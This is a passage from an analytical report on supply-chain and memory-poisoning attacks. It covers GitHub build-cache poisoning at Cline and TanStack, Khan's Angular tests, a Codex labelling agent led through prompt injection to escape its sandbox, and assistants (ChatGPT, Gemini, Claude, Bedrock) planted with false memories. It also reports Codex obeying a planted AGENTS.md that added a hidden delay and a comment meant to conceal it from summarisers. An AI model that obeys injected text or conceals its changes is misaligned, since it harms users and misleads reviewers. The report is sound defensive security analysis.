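The person who wrote the size-measuring job had foreseen some of this danger. They had separated the part that handled outsiders' code from the part that posted comments, and had intended the first part to have read-only permissions. But those permissions don't govern the cache, because GitHub's machines save cache entries with a separate internal credential. Cline's maintainers had also restricted their triage job's permissions, but this too left the cache open. GitHub's change in June 2026 addressed this gap.

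Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated contribution, which started the release job. A second unrelated contribution started another release run about a minute later. Both runs restored the poisoned entry and executed the altered files in it.

### Publishing under TanStack's own identity

TanStack's release job used *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts packages from a particular pipeline job that proves its identity with a short-lived token. It didn't use a long-lived npm token like the one Cline failed to revoke. The malicious code took one of the short-lived tokens from the release machine and used it to send packages straight to npm. The first batch arrived at 19:20:39 and the second at 19:26:14. Together they contained 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

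The malicious code had broken the tests, so both release runs failed and skipped TanStack's own publishing step. The code could still publish, because the permission to publish covered the whole job, not only that step. TanStack's post-mortem notes that any code running in the job could obtain a token, and that nobody reviews individual releases before npm accepts them.

After its own incident, Cline said it had updated its npm publishing to support the same kind of short-lived identity. This helps because a token that soon expires can't stay valid for a week after a botched replacement. It doesn't prevent what happened at TanStack, where the attacker's code was already running inside the job that had permission to publish.

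Publishing under a legitimate identity also removes a warning sign. StepSecurity noticed that an unusual account had published the Cline release, but the malicious TanStack packages came from the expected repository and release job, so checking only the publisher's identity would not have caught them. Outside researchers found them by examining the packages themselves. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from these researchers. It says detection took about 20 minutes, although its own timeline puts the first detailed public report at about 19:50, nearly half an hour after the first batch.

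TanStack thinks it was lucky that the attacker broke the tests, because otherwise the release job would have carried on normally and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages was still slow because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw packages that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark them as deprecated and ask npm's staff to take them down.

The evidence for the cache route is stronger here than in the Cline case. TanStack identified the cache entry, the time the job saved it and the two release runs that restored it. But it wrote its post-mortem on the day of the attack and left some questions open. It still had to confirm from the logs whether the size-measuring job called the caching component, and it did not yet know whether the attacker had also poisoned a second cache.

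The security company Lupin & Holmes offers some outside support for the account. It says its software mapped the same path, from the size-measuring job through the cache to the release job, on 16 April. According to its *TanStack Compromised* (2026), it alerted its clients over the following days, and there was no public disclosure before the attack. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, made after the attack. If it is accurate, the path was discoverable almost four weeks before its first known use.

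### Effects at OpenAI and Grafana Labs

As soon as somebody installed one of the malicious packages, its code searched the machine for credentials, including keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It also tried to spread by republishing any other packages that the victim maintained. TanStack advised everyone who had installed an affected version that day to treat the machine as potentially compromised.

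Two of those machines belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the attacker accessed a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could reach and took a small amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, changed its software or misused the stolen credentials.

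The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to prove its applications are genuine. OpenAI decided to replace them as a precaution, so everyone using its macOS applications had to update by 12 June. The company was already introducing controls that would have blocked the malicious download, but they hadn't yet reached those two machines.

The attack did more damage at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records malicious code running on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC, within a minute or so of the first batch. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the code had exposed but missed one. On 14 May, somebody used it to start copying the company's repositories, and eventually copied all of them. Grafana received a ransom demand on 15 May and refused to pay.

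Most of Grafana's code is public, but the stolen repositories also included private code, internal operational information and business contacts' names and email addresses. The company found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. Mandiant, a security firm Grafana hired to check its findings, found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users. To clean up, Grafana scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and froze non-critical code changes for more than a week.

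Cline and Grafana both suffered the more serious harm days after they thought they had replaced every exposed credential. Deleting a poisoned cache entry stops later runs from restoring it, but any secret that an earlier run leaked remains exposed. An organisation that finds such an entry must therefore identify every credential that each affected run could reach, which is harder than clearing the cache.

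The malicious packages harmed OpenAI and Grafana, whose losses show how far damage can spread from one compromised release. Those losses are not evidence of how the attacker reached TanStack's release job, because the same packages would have done the same harm if the attacker had gained the right to publish them in some other way.

### The two cases compared

| | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
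| Entry | Probably an issue title that Claude obeyed | A proposed code change that an automated job built and ran |
| Shared store | Build cache on the default branch | Build cache on the default branch |
| Privileged reader | Nightly release job | Production release job |
| Credential reached | Long-lived npm token; marketplace tokens were also exposed | Short-lived npm publishing identity |
| Detection | StepSecurity, 14 minutes after the release | Outside researchers, after about 20 to 30 minutes |
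| Certainty | Flaw, hostile issue and unauthorised release established; theft through the cache inferred | Cache route well documented, though TanStack still had log checks to finish |

The agent made a difference only at the entry point. Running a stranger's code in a job with access to the main repository is a well-known mistake, and TanStack acknowledged in its post-mortem that it hadn't audited its jobs for this mistake. Cline's triage job, by contrast, was only supposed to read and answer bug reports. Khan thinks that the individual techniques were all familiar, but that an agent with broad tools gives outsiders an easier way into pipelines they could previously reach only by contributing code or compromising a maintainer.

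A model better at resisting prompt injection might have stopped the attack on Cline at the first step, but it would not have helped TanStack.

### How common such compromises are

Post-mortems can't answer this question. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many projects let outsiders trigger a job that shares a cache with a release job, and how many of those projects attackers had tried to exploit. Khan reports using the cache technique successfully in several other disclosures, so Cline was not the only vulnerable project. But a researcher looking for vulnerable projects will find some, and their number doesn't show what share of all projects is vulnerable.

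Attackers also compromise software releases by routes other than shared caches. Google's threat intelligence group studied a series of compromises that one criminal group carried out between February and May 2026 and found that the attackers first gained access in different ways. In some compromises, they abused the same kind of job trigger as in the TanStack case to take a repository's secrets and write permissions. Counting every supply-chain attack as evidence about shared caches would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

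The known cases could equally be an undercount. Both of these came to light because somebody published a package that outsiders could inspect. An attacker who used a poisoned cache to copy a secret, then used that secret quietly, would leave no such package. Cline gave the all-clear after its audit while somebody outside the company still had a working token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that developers discussing the attack on Reddit said many organisations don't realise their jobs share caches. If so, many probably aren't looking for this kind of attack, though forum comments are weak evidence.

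The number of articles about an incident doesn't show how well established it is. The AI Incident Database lists five reports on Cline, two of them from Cline itself and one from Khan. News sites and security companies have since repeated the account of the cache attack many times, but repeating it adds no evidence of how the token left the nightly job. The database's summary sensibly uses the word "reportedly".

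The Cline case also doesn't give a success rate for the prompt injection. Claude obeyed in all of Khan's tests, but Khan ran them on a mirror, with one model and titles written for the purpose. The unknown account opened several more issues on the real repository after its first attempt. Some attempts may have failed, or the attacker may have been testing later stages of the attack. Bargury's timeline doesn't record how Claude responded to each one.

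## Researchers' demonstrations with caches, artifacts and shared workspaces

Khan tested Cline's triage job on a copy of the repository. This demonstration proved that a path existed under the conditions of the test, but not that anyone had used it. Researchers tend to leave such demonstrations unfinished because completing them could cause harm. For example, conclusively proving that an outsider can publish a malicious version of a popular package would mean publishing one, which would harm everyone who installed it. Most researchers therefore carry out the early steps and argue that the rest would follow. Their headlines usually describe the whole path, so it helps to check which steps they tested.

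### Khan's live test on Angular

*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) showed that an automated job running a stranger's code could compromise more privileged jobs, even if it held no secrets and could only read the repository. The job could still write to the build cache, and more privileged jobs would then restore and run what it had left there. Before 2024, developers commonly ran strangers' code under these restrictions, and Khan had also thought it was safe.

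Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, had a job like this. The job tested anyone's proposed changes without approval, and the only thing worth stealing from it was a key for a testing service. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the attack on a copy of the repository, so they gave Khan permission to try it on the real one. On 9 March 2024, Khan's altered file entered the cache, and a scheduled job restored the file and ran the command in it.

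Khan had prepared the file a few days earlier, and the project had changed since. The mismatch broke Angular's automated jobs, so Khan stopped testing and told Google which cache entries to delete. The test still proved that a job with almost no permissions could get code running in a later job on the live repository, which a test on a copy could not have done. Khan also concluded that an attacker could have taken the keys for deploying Angular's documentation websites, which would have required little further work. Google paid a modest $1,000 because only those websites were at risk.

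Khan found the same weakness in several other projects, including MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, and Besu, a program for the Ethereum blockchain. In Besu's case, an attacker could have published altered copies of the software.

Khan reported to GitHub that a job's ability to write to the cache lasted for hours, even after the job had finished. GitHub replied that this posed no significant security risk because an attacker would need to have compromised the job already. The attacker does need to compromise that first job, but the damage happens in a second job that the attacker has not yet compromised.

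Khan also built a toy program with signed provenance. The signature was genuine and correctly linked the program to harmless source code, but the program printed a different message from the one in the source because the build had restored a poisoned cache. Provenance does not record what was in the cache during the build, and GitHub may delete the cache entry before anyone investigates.

### A second route into Angular

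In December 2025, Khan found another way in, through a job in one of Angular's supporting repositories that only printed details of its own settings. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan distinguishes the steps that were carried out from those that were only argued for, more clearly than most accounts of this kind do.

Khan carried out the first part on the live repository. Code running in the trivial job poisoned the cache, and the next day a scheduled job that updates the project's libraries sent Khan the access token of a bot account. That account could change labels in the main Angular repository but not its code.

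Khan argued that the last part of the attack would work, but nobody tested it. To reach the main code, an attacker would have needed maintainers to approve one of the bot's routine updates and then merge it without noticing a late change. Google was convinced enough to pay $31,337 under its category for supply-chain compromises, and its judgement carries more weight than Khan's because its staff know Angular's systems.

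Khan's account also shows how quickly a demonstration can go out of date. GitHub ended the delayed write access in late 2024, which made cache poisoning harder. A year later, it changed how it enforces the cache's size limit, which made cache poisoning easier again.

### An issue-labelling agent in OpenAI's Codex repository

Unlike the two Angular cases, a case that the security company Depi disclosed in November 2026 involved an AI agent. It occurred in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026) claim in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they gained control over publishing for OpenAI's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. Depi is linked to Lupin & Holmes, which says it mapped the TanStack path before that attack.

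The agent at the start of this path was Codex, which a pipeline job ran on each new issue only to suggest labels. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the documentation for running Codex in pipelines, says that by default only people with write access to a repository can start such a run, and it advises against letting everyone do so. OpenAI's own repository let everyone do so. According to Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on a Russian security news site, the issue's title and body also went straight into Codex's prompt. Cline's setup was nearly the same.

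Depi's scanning software flagged the job. Customers who saw the alert took it for a false positive because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable.

Worty and Madder got Codex to run commands they chose. They then escaped the sandbox, the restricted environment that should contain whatever an agent runs, and extracted credentials belonging to the surrounding pipeline job. With those credentials, they could prepare a poisoned cache entry for a more privileged job that builds and tests Codex's code. From that job, they traced a route to trusted publishing, the mechanism that the TanStack attacker abused.

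### How much of the Codex route Depi proved

Worty and Madder first say that the flaw allowed them to gain control of publishing, but later call it "a potential path" to compromising the package. The published evidence supports the second, weaker claim.

Antipov reports that Depi ran the commands and extracted the credentials in its own test environment, but did not confirm the release of a malicious version of Codex. Stopping there was responsible, but it means that the steps inside OpenAI's release process were inferred and not demonstrated, including one that depended on an OpenAI maintainer taking a particular action.

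Depi's test also used a more permissive mode than OpenAI's public configuration. OpenAI ran Codex in read-only mode, which stops the agent from changing files or using the network, while Depi's mode let the agent edit its workspace. An escape that works with write access might fail without it, so the difference leaves Depi's claim unproven but doesn't refute it. However, OpenAI's documentation warns developers not to rely on read-only mode alone to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges.

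The cache raises a similar doubt. In June 2026, five months before the disclosure, GitHub restricted cache writes from jobs that outsiders trigger, so the route depended on what the labelling job was still allowed to do. Worty and Madder began working together about six months before they published, so they may have found the route before the change.

OpenAI fixed the job by replacing the agent with a direct call to a language model that has no tools for running commands, which aren't needed to choose a label. A stranger can still try to trick the model into choosing the wrong label, but that is a much smaller problem than running code. The fix confirms that OpenAI wanted to remove the old configuration, but not the claim about publishing, since taking unnecessary tools away from an agent that reads strangers' text is sensible even if the rest of the attack would have failed.

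OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000 and was still assessing the final reward in mid-November. Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had infected the official package, and Codex users don't need to install a fix.

### Artifacts built from strangers' code

GitHub's *Artifact poisoning* describes the equivalent problem for artifacts, in which a privileged job downloads a file that an attacker could have altered in an earlier job, then runs code from it. This can happen even when developers split a pipeline as a precaution, so that a job with few permissions runs the contributor's code and a job with more permissions handles the result. The split keeps the contributor's code out of the second job unless the file passed between the jobs contains it.

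In the pipeline for RSSHub, an open-source program that turns websites into news feeds, one job built a packaged copy of the program from a contributor's proposed code and saved it as an artifact. A second job was meant to receive only that file, but it unpacked everything in the artifact over its own working files without checking the contents. A contributor could therefore add a file that the second job would run with permission to change the project's code and packages.

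GitHub Security Lab (2024), GitHub's vulnerability research team, reported the flaw in July 2024 to RSSHub's maintainers, who fixed it that September. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. The advisory includes a harmless test that would print a word in the job's log, but no result from running it on the live project. It also contains no report of anyone taking over the repository, only a warning that the flaw "may lead to a full repository takeover".

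In an earlier case, from 2022, Legit Security, a company that sells pipeline security software, found a flaw in a privileged job in one of the Rust programming language's repositories. The job downloaded a ready-built library from a separate repository, taking the latest artifact with the right name whether it was built from that repository's own code or from a stranger's copy. A stranger could therefore have supplied the library without touching Rust's repository, and the privileged job would have run it with access to secrets and the ability to alter the source code.

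Rust's security team temporarily disabled automated jobs in the affected repository on the day it received the report and fixed the flaw eleven days later. Legit Security published a video of an artifact poisoning attack, but SoS-VO's *Artifact Poisoning in GitHub Actions Imports Malware via Software Pipelines*, a short summary of the research, describes the attack on Rust as simulated. The vulnerability is well established, but there is no sign that an attacker used it.

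More than 12,000 repositories depended on one popular add-on for downloading artifacts from other pipeline runs, and Legit Security considers most such add-ons vulnerable. Fewer projects may have been vulnerable, because a project that specifies exactly which run its file must come from is not open to this attack. GitHub responded by giving developers more information to tell trusted artifacts from untrusted ones, but left the checking to them.

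### An instruction file written by a dependency

With agents, a file can also do damage when a model reads it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The team set up a small program that displayed a greeting and depended on a library the team had made malicious. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting.

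During the build, the library's code wrote an AGENTS.md file into the workspace. Codex treated the file as the project's own instructions and followed it. Codex added a five-minute delay to the start of the program and left the greeting unchanged. It also added a code comment meant to keep AI summarisers from mentioning the delay, and the summary of the proposed change did not mention it.

The boundary between a library's output and the project owner's instructions failed. Because the library was already in Codex's environment, the lack of internet access during the test made no difference.

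NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised library, and whether a reviewer would see the delay among the changed lines. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already have malicious code running in the project.

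OpenAI is right that a malicious library could slow the program down by itself, or do something worse. But the instruction file also lets the attacker use the agent to write the harmful change into the project's own source code, where it would remain after the maintainers found and removed the library. A person reading every line would surely question a five-minute delay but might not question a subtler flaw, and NVIDIA argued in its reply to OpenAI that manual review has limits.

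NVIDIA describes one scenario and gives no count of trials, so it is unclear how often Codex would obey such a file. The test also took place within a single task, in a new, isolated environment. The instruction file could influence a later run only if the workspace persisted after the task or someone saved the file to the repository.

### Build machines that nobody wipes

Some workspaces persist from one job to the next. GitHub provides a fresh machine for each job, but a project can also connect its own machines. SecurityWeek reports that a machine connected in the default way is not wiped between jobs, so an outsider who runs code on it once can keep access to it. Khan and another researcher, John Stawinski, looked for public projects with this weakness.

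Khan (2024), in *Web3's Achilles' Heel*, found that anyone who could fix a typo in the repository of Astar Network, a blockchain project, could have modified the program files the project released. Astar had connected a reusable machine to a public repository and did not require approval for jobs started by proposed changes. Newcomers usually become recognised contributors through small corrections such as typo fixes, so the requirement was easy to meet.

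GitHub made the same mistake with the repository for its runner images, the templates for the fresh machines it lends out. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan (2023) reports gaining access to internal infrastructure and secrets, a finding for which GitHub paid $20,000. Khan thought an attacker could very likely have put malicious code into the templates. That would have affected every customer who used these machines, including those who chose them to avoid leftovers from earlier jobs.

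PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, was vulnerable too. The researchers' account lists secrets that PyTorch's pipeline used, including keys for its cloud storage and tokens for automated accounts. These secrets were potential targets, but their presence in the pipeline doesn't prove that an outsider could extract them.

An agent working on a reused machine would be exposed to the same kind of attack, although none of these attacks needed an agent. OpenAI advises developers to make Codex the last step in a job, so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes. If nobody wipes the machine between jobs, the next job can inherit those changes too.

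### What the later run does with the content

A job that restores a poisoned cache runs its contents, so the attack works as long as the altered files fit the project. Files that don't fit tend to break something, as happened at Angular and TanStack.

Artifacts usually end up as running code too, but the receiving job requests a particular file, so the job's author can normally say what should arrive. RSSHub's second job needed one packaged program, and Rust's needed a library built from one repository's official code. Both jobs omitted a check that their authors could have specified exactly.

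When a later job starts on a reused machine, the earlier job's files, and possibly its programs, are still present. The later job doesn't download or restore the attacker's content, so there is no such step at which to check it. A project that reuses machines is still exposed even if it has stopped using caches and artifacts in its releases.

An instruction file is less reliable for an attacker than an altered library, but it can be plain prose, which a scanner for malicious programs may not flag. NVIDIA's test involved all three kinds of harm in turn. The machine executed the library, Codex followed the instructions in the file that the library wrote, and a reviewer who believed the summary would have approved a change nobody had asked for.

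## Memory poisoning shown on commercial assistants and seen in use

A personal assistant such as ChatGPT has no release job, and its low-trust and high-trust runs usually belong to the same person. Someone might ask it to summarise a stranger's web page on Monday and to go through their email on Thursday. Monday's session is low-trust because it reads a stranger's text, and Thursday's is high-trust because it reads private data. Both run under one account and may have the same tools, so a permission check would not distinguish them. The assistant's memory can carry information from the first session into the second.

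### How a stranger's page becomes the user's history

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) breaks the attack into three steps. The attacker must get the assistant to write to its memory, control what it writes, and have a later session retrieve the entry. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory, because the assistant writes the entry.

A page may ask the assistant to remember something, and the assistant may comply as if the user had asked. A page can also state a false claim that looks worth keeping, since assistants often have standing instructions to save anything relevant. Other systems create memories by summarizing a conversation when it ends or grows too long, and that conversation may include text from a stranger. Some agents also turn a finished task into a procedure that they follow the next time they get a similar task.

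Dash and colleagues found no robust way to track where memory entries come from in current systems, so an agent in a later session treats an entry as trusted knowledge whether the user typed it or a web page supplied it.

### OpenAI closed the leak but not the way in

In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT's memory feature launched, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, Rehberger sent a more serious demonstration, later published as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. After a user of the Mac app opened an untrusted page or document, ChatGPT stored an instruction from it in memory. In every new conversation, ChatGPT then sent the user's messages and its own replies to a server the attacker controlled.

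The data left through a weakness that OpenAI had known about since April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version, and later released Mac and Android apps with the same weakness. It fixed the Mac app in September 2024. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended memory to free users and several paid plans at the start of that month.

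OpenAI's fix stopped the data from leaving, but Rehberger wrote at the time that a website could still save arbitrary memories. In information-flow terms, the fix addressed secrecy but not integrity.

Rehberger's video shows the whole sequence working, and OpenAI's fix confirms that the leak was real. Rehberger gives no count of attempts. One version of the attack stopped working in July, and he later found another that worked.

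A year later, the security company Radware demonstrated a similar attack. By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used connected apps such as Gmail. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a chat could still read memory first and use the apps afterwards. A shared file could also still make ChatGPT save memories. In one demonstration, such a file led ChatGPT to leak data from every later conversation. In another demonstration, ChatGPT gave harmful advice based on altered memories of the user's medical history.

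Radware says that Bugcrowd, the service that received the report, reproduced the attack within four days, and that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report. The outside reproduction matters because Radware sells protection for AI agents. Tenable, another security company, reported its own set of ChatGPT flaws in *HackedGPT*, and some of those also persisted between chats.

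OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that mainly improves protection against data theft by limiting or disabling features that could send data out. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). The setting doesn't change memory, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, and instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong.

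### Gemini's protection lasted one turn

Google had anticipated that a document might tell Gemini to save a memory, so Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted data. This protection ended after that turn, even though the document's text was still in the conversation. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Gemini took the user's next reply as permission to save false personal details from an uploaded document. When later asked for the user's age, Gemini gave the false one it had saved.

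Rehberger reported this in December 2024 and published it early the next year. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That rating had some merit, because only paying subscribers had the feature, the victim had to keep chatting after opening the document, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it saved something. Rehberger replied that the effect on one person could still be serious. He wanted Gemini to ask the user before storing any memory, and to ask before using any sensitive tool once a conversation has taken in untrusted data. The second change would amount to a low-water mark for the whole conversation, with exceptions the user could grant.

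Google said its product team might still fix the problem. Rehberger promised to update the article if that happened, but the article has no such update. Gemini's memory has changed a good deal since then. MemoryPlugin's *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory*, a vendor's comparison, describes a broader feature called Personal Intelligence that applies across all of a user's Gemini chats. We can't tell from a 2024 test whether the same attack would work on this feature.

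### Claude saw the trick and saved the memories anyway

In spring 2026, Rehberger tested Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, with an image containing false facts about the user. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Claude saved these to memory in five of ten attempts, even though its reasoning in all ten either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether to store the information.

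With only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. Rehberger also used a new account to keep older chats from affecting the outcome, and an account in daily use might behave differently.

Anthropic's instructions to Claude forbid it to store commands word for word, and Rehberger found it harder to plant instructions in reasoning models such as Claude. But Claude still stored false facts. An attacker who can't get a later session to follow planted instructions may therefore try to mislead it with false information instead.

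Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue, much as OpenAI had done two years earlier. It suggested another address, from which Rehberger never heard back. That classification makes more sense for a model's error of judgement than for a memory file that strangers can write to.

### Unit 42 used the session summary as the carrier

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that did not require the assistant to choose to save anything. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who was tricked.

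When a Bedrock session ends or times out, a language model summarises what the user wanted and what the assistant did. The model's input is the whole conversation, including the text of any web page the assistant fetched. Bedrock then places the summary in the system instructions for that user's later sessions.

The victim gave the assistant a link to a national parks guide that contained hidden text aimed at the summariser. The assistant answered normally, because the hidden text had nothing to do with the question. When the session ended, the summariser treated part of the page as its own instructions and included the attacker's instruction in the summary. When the victim booked a flight a few days later, the assistant completed the booking and silently sent its details to the attacker's server.

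The stranger's text gained trust twice, first when it entered the summary and again when Bedrock put the summary among the system instructions, which strongly influence what a model does. Amazon's default summary template made the first step easier because it contained an instruction to leave out no detail of the conversation and had no separate rule for text from web pages.

The agent ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model with the default templates for conversations and summaries. Unit 42 left off Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that can block prompt injections, and called this a minimally protected configuration. Amazon welcomed the research but said that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on existing Bedrock features, and that Guardrails with the policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock itself had no vulnerability and that its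 built-in protections could counter this attack.

Amazon may well be right, but Unit 42 reports no test with Guardrails on and does not say how often the attack worked with them off. The demonstration shows that an ordinary summary can carry an outsider's instruction into later sessions. The number of real agents it applies to depends on how many developers leave the filter off, and nobody has published that figure.

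Unit 42 examined Amazon's agent services again in April 2026. It found that the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, created permissions so broad that any agent in an account could read and alter every other agent's memory. An attacker would first have to take over one of the agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) replied that these permissions "should never be used in a production system". In its own guidance, AWS puts shared memory without checks on writes at the lowest maturity level.

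### Fifty attempts by 31 companies

Ordinary businesses have also tried to plant promotional memories in people's AI assistants. In a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts that tried to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The prompts were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for the summary the reader expected with an instruction to remember the company, usually as a trusted source or an authority to cite in future. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

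Companies were behind these prompts, including one that sold security products, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. It traced the practice to free software advertised as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory. Marketers discuss the practice openly. Search Engine Land writes that such buttons, among other things, save a page to an assistant's persistent memory, but cautions that they don't guarantee citations.

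Unlike the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, these links put the company's text in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. Microsoft's Copilot has a defence that distinguishes user instructions from outside content, but this may not help much when the outside content arrives as user input.

Microsoft's count of attempts is good evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memory, but the study does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an entry or how many later answers changed. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. Microsoft's most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions because of a planted recommendation, is invented.

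The 50 prompts can't be used to calculate a rate either, because Microsoft gives no total for the links it reviewed, and a button that nobody forwarded by email would not have appeared in that traffic. Its conclusion that the technique is "already widespread" is reasonable as a description of marketing practice, but not of how many assistants have been compromised.

Many of the websites had comment sections or forums. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a whole site might trust anything a stranger posts there. Microsoft did not observe this happening.

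### Whether a stored preference changes the answer

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) covers part of what Microsoft left unmeasured. In this audit of six models, memories of preferences for particular news outlets changed which sources the models cited, while a memory about houseplants made no detectable difference, so the effect depended on the memory's content. The researchers supplied the memories themselves, so the audit tested the effect of stored memories but not whether a button can store them.

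A planted preference can also make an assistant leave out information the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives the example of someone with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator out of the rain. An assistant with a stored preference for short answers suggests a spot under an eave and omits the warning about carbon monoxide. A single line in a document or email could plant such a preference. Microsoft advises users to question recommendations that look suspicious, but this user would see only a short, accurate answer.

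### What users can see and delete

Rehberger wanted assistants to ask before saving a memory. ChatGPT and Claude save much of their memory without being asked and let users review it afterwards. Neither company's help article describes a step in which the user approves an ordinary memory before it is stored. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the closest equivalent, which covers sensitive topics such as health and religion. Claude saves these only if the user has opted in, and it shows a notice each time. Anthropic presents this as a privacy measure, but the notice would also alert a user to a planted medical condition.

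Reviewing an assistant's memory has become easier. In May 2026, ChatGPT began listing memories, chats, files and emails that contributed to a response. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor, although UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026) tells users that they can now see exactly what shaped an answer. Claude has shown its memories by topic since an update on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026).

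Since the same update, chats have shared Claude's memories with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for multistep tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. A false memory saved during a chat about a stranger's document can therefore reach a run that acts on the user's behalf. Projects still have separate memories.

Claude's older memory system removed a conversation from memory when the user deleted it. In the new system, entries stay until the user deletes them individually, much as ChatGPT's saved memories do. ChatGPT also has an option to stop mentioning something, but this only reduces the information's use and leaves the source in place. OpenAI advises anyone who wants information gone to remove it from files and connected apps as well, which would include deleting a malicious email if that was the source.

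An ordinary user's strongest protection is probably to open a stranger's document in a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. Neither creates memories, so the document can't write to memory, much as GitHub's read-only cache keeps jobs that outsiders trigger from writing to the cache. The protection ends if the user later saves a temporary chat, because saving turns it into a regular chat.

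### What investigators can reconstruct

An investigator tracing a poisoned memory needs the text of the entry, the time it appeared and the material that produced it. Commercial systems differ in how much of this they keep.

| System | Evidence of what it stored | Evidence of how the entry got there |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details; a list of saved memories in the older version | Sources under some responses; version history on some plans |
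| Claude | A full list by topic; data exports | Anthropic does not log individual members' edits |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A list for the user; searches by administrators | No audit log entries for memory actions |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Traces of memory interactions | Logs of each prompt and response |

Bedrock offers the most complete record. In an attack like Unit 42's, the logged prompt for the summary would contain the hostile page's text, and the logged response would contain the instruction the summariser took from it.

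Copilot administrators can find a suspicious memory, but Microsoft confirms that saving or changing one creates no entry in its audit system. A roadmap entry published in August describes a feature that would partly address this by preserving old versions of Copilot memories for investigations (Microsoft, 2026).

ChatGPT's newer memory poses another difficulty because it revises entries in the background. OpenAI designed it to do this to keep entries current, for instance by changing a planned trip into a past one. An investigator who finds an entry months later may be reading a rewritten version.

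Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. Microsoft sensibly tells users to delete memories they don't recognise and to clear the whole store from time to time. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted ChatGPT saved memory, but for no more than 30 days. An organisation that suspects an attack would do better to copy the entries before deleting them.

Microsoft gives security teams searches that find suspicious promotional links in emails and Teams messages. Some customers can also find the people who clicked them. The search tool covers up to 30 days of raw data, but a planted recommendation may not surface until much later. A recorded click shows only that someone opened the link, so without an audit entry for the saved memory, an investigator has to infer that the click produced it.

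## Controlled experiments on poisoned memory and shared records

Microsoft's review of promotional prompts counted attempts but did not measure their effects. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the hostile text themselves, so they can check whether it enters memory, whether a later session retrieves it and what the agent then does.

### Three stages between a hostile text and harm

Stored content does harm only if an agent writes it to memory, a later run retrieves it and that run acts on it. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

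P(harm) = P(write) × P(retrieve given write) × P(act given retrieval)

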